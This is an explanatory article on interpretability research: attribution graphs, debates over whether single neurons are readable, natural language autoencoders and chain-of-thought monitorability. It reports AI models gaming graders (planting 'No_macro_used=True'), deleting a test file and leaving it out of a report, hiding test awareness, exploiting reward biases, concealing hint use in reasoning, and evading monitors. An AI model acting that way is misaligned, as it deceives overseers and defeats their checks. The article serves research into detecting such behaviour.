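Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They finalize the labels and groups before measuring the results, so they cannot relabel a group to fit an unexpected outcome.

For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate step for Texas as well as a shortcut that bypasses it. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. The features for naming a capital hardly changed, as expected from the graph. In another test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

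Researchers tested the lookup feature for 6 and 9 on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which the model predicted correctly. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, with the last digit expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

Changes in the output are the best evidence here. The researchers hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond directly as the graph predicts, even if the graph is wrong. Later features can respond differently, because the graph may omit other influences on them or include indirect effects that don't exist in the real model.

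### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small part of what the model computes. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic estimated that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

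Some of the gaps come from the method. Because the researchers fix the attention weights, a graph can show that information about the 9 in "59" reached the equals sign, but not why an attention head moved it there. This limitation probably matters in an example from Ameisen and colleagues, where the model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affected which tokens the attention heads attended to.

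The error terms are another gap, because they can influence features and the output but the graph doesn't show what influences them. If a large share of a feature's input comes from an error term, the analyst can't trace that part of the computation further back.

A missing feature can also be hard to interpret. In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

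An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers don't know how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition. In principle, they could study all prompts at once by analysing the transcoder's weights directly, and Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition of small numbers. In general, though, these weights are harder to interpret than a graph because they include many connections between largely unrelated features.

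### More than one explanation can fit

An explanation can pass every test and still not be the only one that would. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logic functions such as *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, including

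(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the same result for every input, so outputs alone can't show which one a network uses. Even interventions on the intermediate steps, which should help, didn't single out one explanation in these networks. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. Statisticians call this a lack of *identifiability*.

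The journal test has a similar weakness. A model that added digits from the right and carried would also have changed 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. The result confirms that the lookup feature determines the last digit, but not whether the model carries. It would be more informative to swap in digits that don't carry, such as by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 in "36+59" with one for 1 and 2. The school method would then give 83, while the parallel paths would give 93 because the estimated size would still be near 92.

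Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it correctly predicts what the model will do and how to change it. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a wrong sum, but not for deciding whether the model's description of its own method is correct, because that means choosing between two methods that both give 95. The other is to set stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe similar calls for claims about model internals that others can reproduce and an experiment could prove wrong.

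A third response is that explanations of different parts of a network constrain one another, as intersecting words do in a crossword. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI startup, has argued along these lines. But Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations even after examining their networks completely, so knowing every part doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. It is not yet known whether large models are more constrained than these tiny networks.

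### Are single neurons readable after all?

Cammarata also questions whether researchers need learned features at all. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. A neuron in this kind of model can have positive or negative values, and each sign counts as one *neuron pole*. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

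He studies the neurons themselves, follows how they develop during training, and looks for one description that covers everything a neuron responds to. He calls the most common pattern *recursive generalization*. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a small extension of the previous one, but the neuron's responses would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw them only at the end of training.

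Cammarata also re-examined what had been the standard example of polysemanticity, a neuron in an older image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Such checks matter because a vague enough description, chosen after seeing what the neuron responds to, could fit almost any set of inputs.

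The figures that appeared in the debate measure different things:

| Model | Year of audit | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The newsletter thezvi points out that the figures behind the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent aren't directly comparable. The two audits of GPT-2 XL used the same network, so the rise to 70 percent must come from better tools, a different standard or both. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. He advises against treating them as precise.

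IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the research interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but still find it hard to guarantee that their picture is complete. A neuron for pointed objects could have a very different role when it is active alongside certain others.

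Goodfire published the technical evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) groups the small circuits around a neuron into *modes*, each corresponding to one job. AI agents write a description of the neuron, and the researchers test how well it predicts when the neuron will be active, which is a stricter standard than whether the description seems to fit.

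They also measured how few neurons a model needs at each token. For each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called *experts*, plus one shared block. In each layer, the researchers kept only the most strongly active neurons in the selected experts, set the others to zero, and left the shared block unchanged. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

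inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and allowed the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have many more neurons in total, so the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an analyst who wants to explain one token in a large model may have thousands of labels to combine.

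Researchers disagree partly because some look at a neuron's inputs and others at its effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" both times. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This result is narrower than Goodfire's claim, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

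Neurons may also be a practical basis for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a circuit made of neurons needs no more units than one made of sparse-autoencoder features, and they built a tracing method that uses neurons directly. The method doesn't need a transcoder, so its graph has no error terms from a transcoder's inaccurate predictions. An analyst would still have to explain why attention heads moved information from one token to another.

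### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main tasks are to detect harmful aims that a model doesn't state and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies, at various levels of detail, how models reason and how they generalize from training.

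One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, overseers will catch fewer problems by reading text, so Lindsey wants better methods for monitoring activations.

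Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such an incident want to know what influenced the model's decision, and they may need an answer long before anyone can describe the whole network. Neither reason rules out a complete description.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) explains that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make advanced AI safer, and that it measures its progress on them with experiments.

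## Translating activations into sentences

Lenses and attribution graphs produce tokens or features that someone still has to interpret. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes an activation in English sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method and tested it on several Claude models. Anthropic's researchers have found real faults using these descriptions, but the descriptions also contain many invented details.

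### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the *target model*, whose activations the researchers want to describe. The *activation verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *activation reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation.

The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. The program replaces that token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

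If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely.

This formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read texts cut off at random points and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries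 from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from this starting point kept the descriptions fluent. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses about what a model is "thinking" introduce unknown biases.

They measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

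FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training on the summaries alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score is based on comparing vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the sentences are true.

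Older methods also turn activations into text. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) inserts an activation into a prompt, which an ordinary model then continues. LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) trains a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) extended LatentQA to more kinds of training data.

| Method | What the describing model learns from |
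|---|---|
| Patchscopes | No additional training |
| LatentQA | Questions about activations, with answers known from the original prompt |
| Activation Oracles | The same kind of questions, plus classification tasks and predicting nearby text |
| NLA | Summaries of text, then the accuracy of the reconstruction |

LatentQA and Activation Oracles can answer a specific question, but the question may suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model has identified a user as Russian could just guess yes. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected mention of Russian is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percent.

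### One description in full

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers applied the NLA at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The table summarizes the five passages of the resulting description.

| Passage | Comparison with the text so far |
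|---|---|
| A humorous verse, probably ending with a rhyme about a rabbit | Matches the later ending, but quotes a line that isn't in the text |
| Playful poetry under the heading "Foolish poetry!" | Right kind of text, invented heading |
| Amateur writing that includes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | Invented quotation |
| A joke that will reveal "A hopping, hungry rabbit" | Matches the later ending |
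| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | False; the line ends with "it" |

The rabbit appears in every passage about the ending, while most of the false details appear once. The researchers therefore recommend looking for themes and repeated claims, and checking individual details against the text.

To test whether the planned rhyme influenced the output, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, they replaced the activation at the line break with

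h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, as in "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. It did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

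The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description so that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting direction at one token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often with this direction than with a random one.

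The researchers conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker reading. The added direction carries the content of the edited sentence, so the model may respond as if that sentence had been in the prompt. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

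### Clues for auditors

The descriptions are most convincing when they led to something the researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote it, as if the user were a native Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

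Where a word appears can matter as much as the word. In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared only in the description of the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active at the original problem, and they outweighed the features for 92 that came from the tool's result.

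Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a case of apparent cheating during training. The model had to complete a task without using macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned one.

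| Position in the transcript | Excerpts from the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Tokens of "No_macro_used=True" | "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", "possibly to cheat detection" |
| Same tokens | "signaling the script avoids certain tools, given the anti-macro task framing" |
| Other tokens | "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions" |
| End of the session | "potentially a 'loophole' response" |

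The variable's name and the macros are visible in the script, so the descriptions add only a possible motive, to fool an automated check. But a verbalizer is a full language model and might infer this motive from the same suspicious details. Anthropic did not test whether the model's representation of a grader affected what the model did.

In a second case, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify and didn't mention this in its final report. Immediately after the deletion, the descriptions included "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'", and about 10 percent of the tokens had descriptions mentioning a grader. The system prompt had already mentioned a reward. Sparse-autoencoder features suggested that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none referred to a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions here because so many of them agree, and suspects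 that its autoencoder was too small to include a feature for graders.

### Unwritten suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so in writing. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. Another language model graded the descriptions, and a transcript was flagged if at least one description indicated a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them.

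According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, this method flagged signs that the model suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It flagged such signs in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was less than 1 percent in claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

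It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4 percent as a rough noise level. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text.

The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If 0.1 percent of descriptions were false alarms, independently of one another, checking 50 of them would flag

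1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

of transcripts by mistake. The researchers warn that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's written responses did. The 50 random tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a passage didn't mention one.

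Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were within the noise.

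Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also pass these checks. One description counted as awareness supports their point. It only called the text "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a familiar format without expecting anyone to grade its answer.

The tests of Mythos Preview measured this differently, using one description per turn, taken at the colon after "Assistant". In simulated audits, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, usually with no mention of it in the text. In ordinary coding sessions, it found them in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent. A linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the descriptions. The probe was noisy, so this doesn't show which method was wrong, but it leaves the individual rates with little independent support.

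### Finding a hidden aim

For a test with a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system. This variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned about 52 such biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes.

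An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon; listing odd behaviours wasn't enough. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

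The advantage depended on what else the agent could use. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They did not help when the agent could search only the first part, which contained the documents about the invented study, because a simple search usually found those documents. NLAs never significantly increased the number of odd behaviours that the agents found.

The researchers' choice of layer could have favoured the NLA. They trained it just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for the biases. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but didn't mention the scoring system. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. But the sparse autoencoder used the same layer, so the layer alone doesn't explain the difference between the two tools.

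The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It could have added this knowledge when describing an activation that represented only, say, an unnecessary ingredient. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the aim, but it weakens the evidence that the activation represented the aim. An NLA that started from the unmodified Haiku model would help to show whether the aim came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

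### Why false sentences survive training

A false detail can improve a reconstruction if it carries correct information about the subject. Suppose a text mentions King Jungjong of Korea's Joseon dynasty. If the description "Korean history" gives a reconstruction error of 0.3, and "a text about King Sejong", another ruler of the dynasty, gives an error of 0.2, training favours the second description even though it names the wrong king.

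Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers describe the rate of false claims as substantial and found that it stayed roughly flat during training.

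Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested all four. One language model compared each claim in a description with the source text. Another received only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

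| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description they take up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 68% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 57% | 99% |

In one example, the text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correctly about someone's real name, but it contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

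An unsupported claim can still be true. At the line break in the couplet, a claim that the model plans to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported because the word hasn't appeared yet, even though an auditor would hope to learn this. The figures therefore measure how far a description goes beyond the text. Some of what it adds may be accurate, but the invented names show that much of it isn't.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative, but the share of unsupported claims rose, whereas it had stayed flat in Anthropic's tests. A different training signal, which rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations, limited this rise and kept most of the gain in information.

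*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether one of the released NLAs could distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The NLA's reconstructor turned each of two descriptions into a vector, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. When the alternatives described other conversations, the correct description won all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time across 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

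The test treats the NLA's original descriptions as true, but the results from Lek and colleagues suggest that many of these descriptions also had errors, which would make the comparison less clear. But the reconstructor also had an advantage over any human auditor, because it could compare both versions with the real activation. The result supports Šekrst and Geld's main argument that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that the description is true.

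A secret code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï's paraphrasing test had a similar result.

Rewarding true claims directly helps to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, an Anthropic-affiliated study of Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added such a reward for the last 50 training steps, and checkable claims became substantially more accurate. Using a reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward can apply only to claims that a judge can verify from the text, and it is uncertain whether claims about hidden aims also become more accurate.

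Longer training doesn't reliably help either. In the same study, all the scores improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, descriptions of mathematical steps and of when a text was written got worse, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

### Does the description add anything to the text?

A verbalizer could recover much of the prompt from an activation and then comment on the prompt as any reader might. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this possibility for methods that came before NLAs by comparing verbalizers given a model's activations with ones given only the original text. On some of the usual tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing, so good scores on those tasks don't show that a verbalizer reports anything specific to the target model.

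The same problem affects some of the evidence for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five tasks they used to track training. They used these tasks to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that NLAs were necessary.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. The model did better with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than with the document in almost all of the 32 ways they asked. However, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone. So the information was in the text, and the NLA made it available to a model that couldn't otherwise report it.

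Models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it provide clearer evidence that descriptions can contain information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs made for the original models to the versions trained this way, without training the NLAs further. Three versions of the same model received identical text, but the descriptions of their activations differed, so the differences must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that an NLA still reconstructs activations well after its target model has been lightly trained further.

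A secret word is easy to find because it influences much of what the model does. An aim that affects only a few tokens is harder to find, partly because of the computation required. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried to save computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. Averaging made the secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. It helped detect made-up facts, which affected longer passages, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the passage.

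Developers might also be tempted to use NLAs during training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, warns that rewarding a model when its descriptions look harmless could teach it to produce activations that the verbalizer describes that way, which would make the descriptions less useful for audits.

For some questions, an auditor may do just as well with the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study that used several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

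## Reading the reasoning a model writes out

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Researchers first obtained such text by asking ordinary models to think step by step. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought because this helps them reach correct answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an ordinary model's chain of thought deserves less trust because it is part of the model's output. The training that makes the model's answers look helpful and harmless therefore also shapes its reasoning.

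A chain of thought is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 couldn't have influenced its answer, because Claude gave the account afterward. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but may still leave out something that mattered.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints about the answers into test questions. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with C. The tester asks again, adding a line that says an expert prefers A, and the model switches to A. Since nothing else in the prompt has changed, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the chain of thought mentions it:

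admission rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Some answers change by chance because sampling is random. If 34 of 100 answers move from C to the hinted A, while 4 move to B and 4 to D, about 4 of the moves to A would probably have happened without the hint, so the hint accounts for about 30.

According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in an average of 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

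Despite these figures, the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer. In July 2026, as Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option A first, write an argument for it and then follow that argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the argument is part of the cause, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model started with A. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

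The hint test therefore measures whether the text discloses one particular influence. An auditor who suspects that a model used a leaked answer key needs this information. To find out whether the written steps affect the answer, she can edit one and let the model continue. Similar edits in the GPT-3.5 experiments replaced single tokens, and some changed the final answer.

### Why a long computation has to pass through the text

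A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest current models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one within a pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps in a pass can build on one another, however long the text is.

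Writing a token gets around this limit. The model feeds the new token into its first layer, so a result that took every layer to compute can become the starting point of another full pass.

Suppose a model has four layers, and each can apply the rule "double the number and subtract 3" once. Starting from 5, one pass produces 7, 11, 19 and 35. To apply the rule eight times, the model has to write down 35, and the next pass can then produce 67, 131, 259 and 515. The written number is part of the computation, so changing it to 36 before the second pass should change the answer to 531.

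This is the main reason to expect written reasoning to be informative on hard problems. But the same model might have learned a shortcut. Each step doubles the number's distance from 3, so eight steps multiply the starting distance of 2 by 256, which gives 512, and adding 3 gives 515. That calculation might fit into four layers, in which case the model wouldn't need to write out any steps. Whether a task is too long for one pass depends on the method the model uses, which an inspector usually doesn't know.

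Even when a result has to pass through the text, a model could in principle disguise it, for example by encoding 35 in its choice of synonyms, and a reader would see only an ordinary sentence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in this way.

The argument also covers only the results that later steps need. It doesn't show that a model will write out its motives or outside influences, because these may take very little computation. In a single pass, a model can easily choose A because an expert prefers it. A model may therefore depend on its written steps to solve a difficult equation but never mention the hint that determined its answer to an easier question.

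### Computing behind a row of dots

Text can also let a model do more computation even when a reader can learn nothing from the text. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on artificial problems, with rows of dots in place of written reasoning. On some problems, the models did much better with these *filler tokens* than when they had to answer immediately.

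The dots contain no information, but each one adds a position with its own residual stream. The model can work on a different part of the problem at each position and use attention to collect the results at the end. One of the tasks was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, which suits this method because the model can check many combinations independently.

Dots add parallel work but no extra depth. Even with a hundred dots, the four-layer model in the example couldn't apply its rule eight times in a row unless it had learned the shortcut. Pfau and colleagues also found that models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data. Large commercial models of the time generally gained nothing from filler.

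By December 2025, this had begun to change. Ryan Greenblatt found that some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, solved somewhat more mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning if the prompt repeated the problem or contained filler, such as a long sequence of counting numbers. So a text's length is a poor measure of how much of the model's computation it shows. Ordinary words in a chain of thought could also serve as filler, if the model uses their positions for computation unrelated to their meaning.

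### What an overseer can detect

A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. If a model writes that it is going to delete a failing test, an overseer can step in, even if the text doesn't explain how the model arrived at the idea. *Monitorability* measures how well someone can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test:

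| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change in the prompt affected the answer | The tester adds a hint |
| Process | How the model reached the answer | The model could have calculated a result or looked it up |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a certain property | The code contains a security flaw |

The monitor is usually another language model, because models produce far too much reasoning for people to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

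A monitor can also do worse when it reads the reasoning. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have flagged. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which could matter here but doesn't by itself explain why the same monitor did worse with more text.

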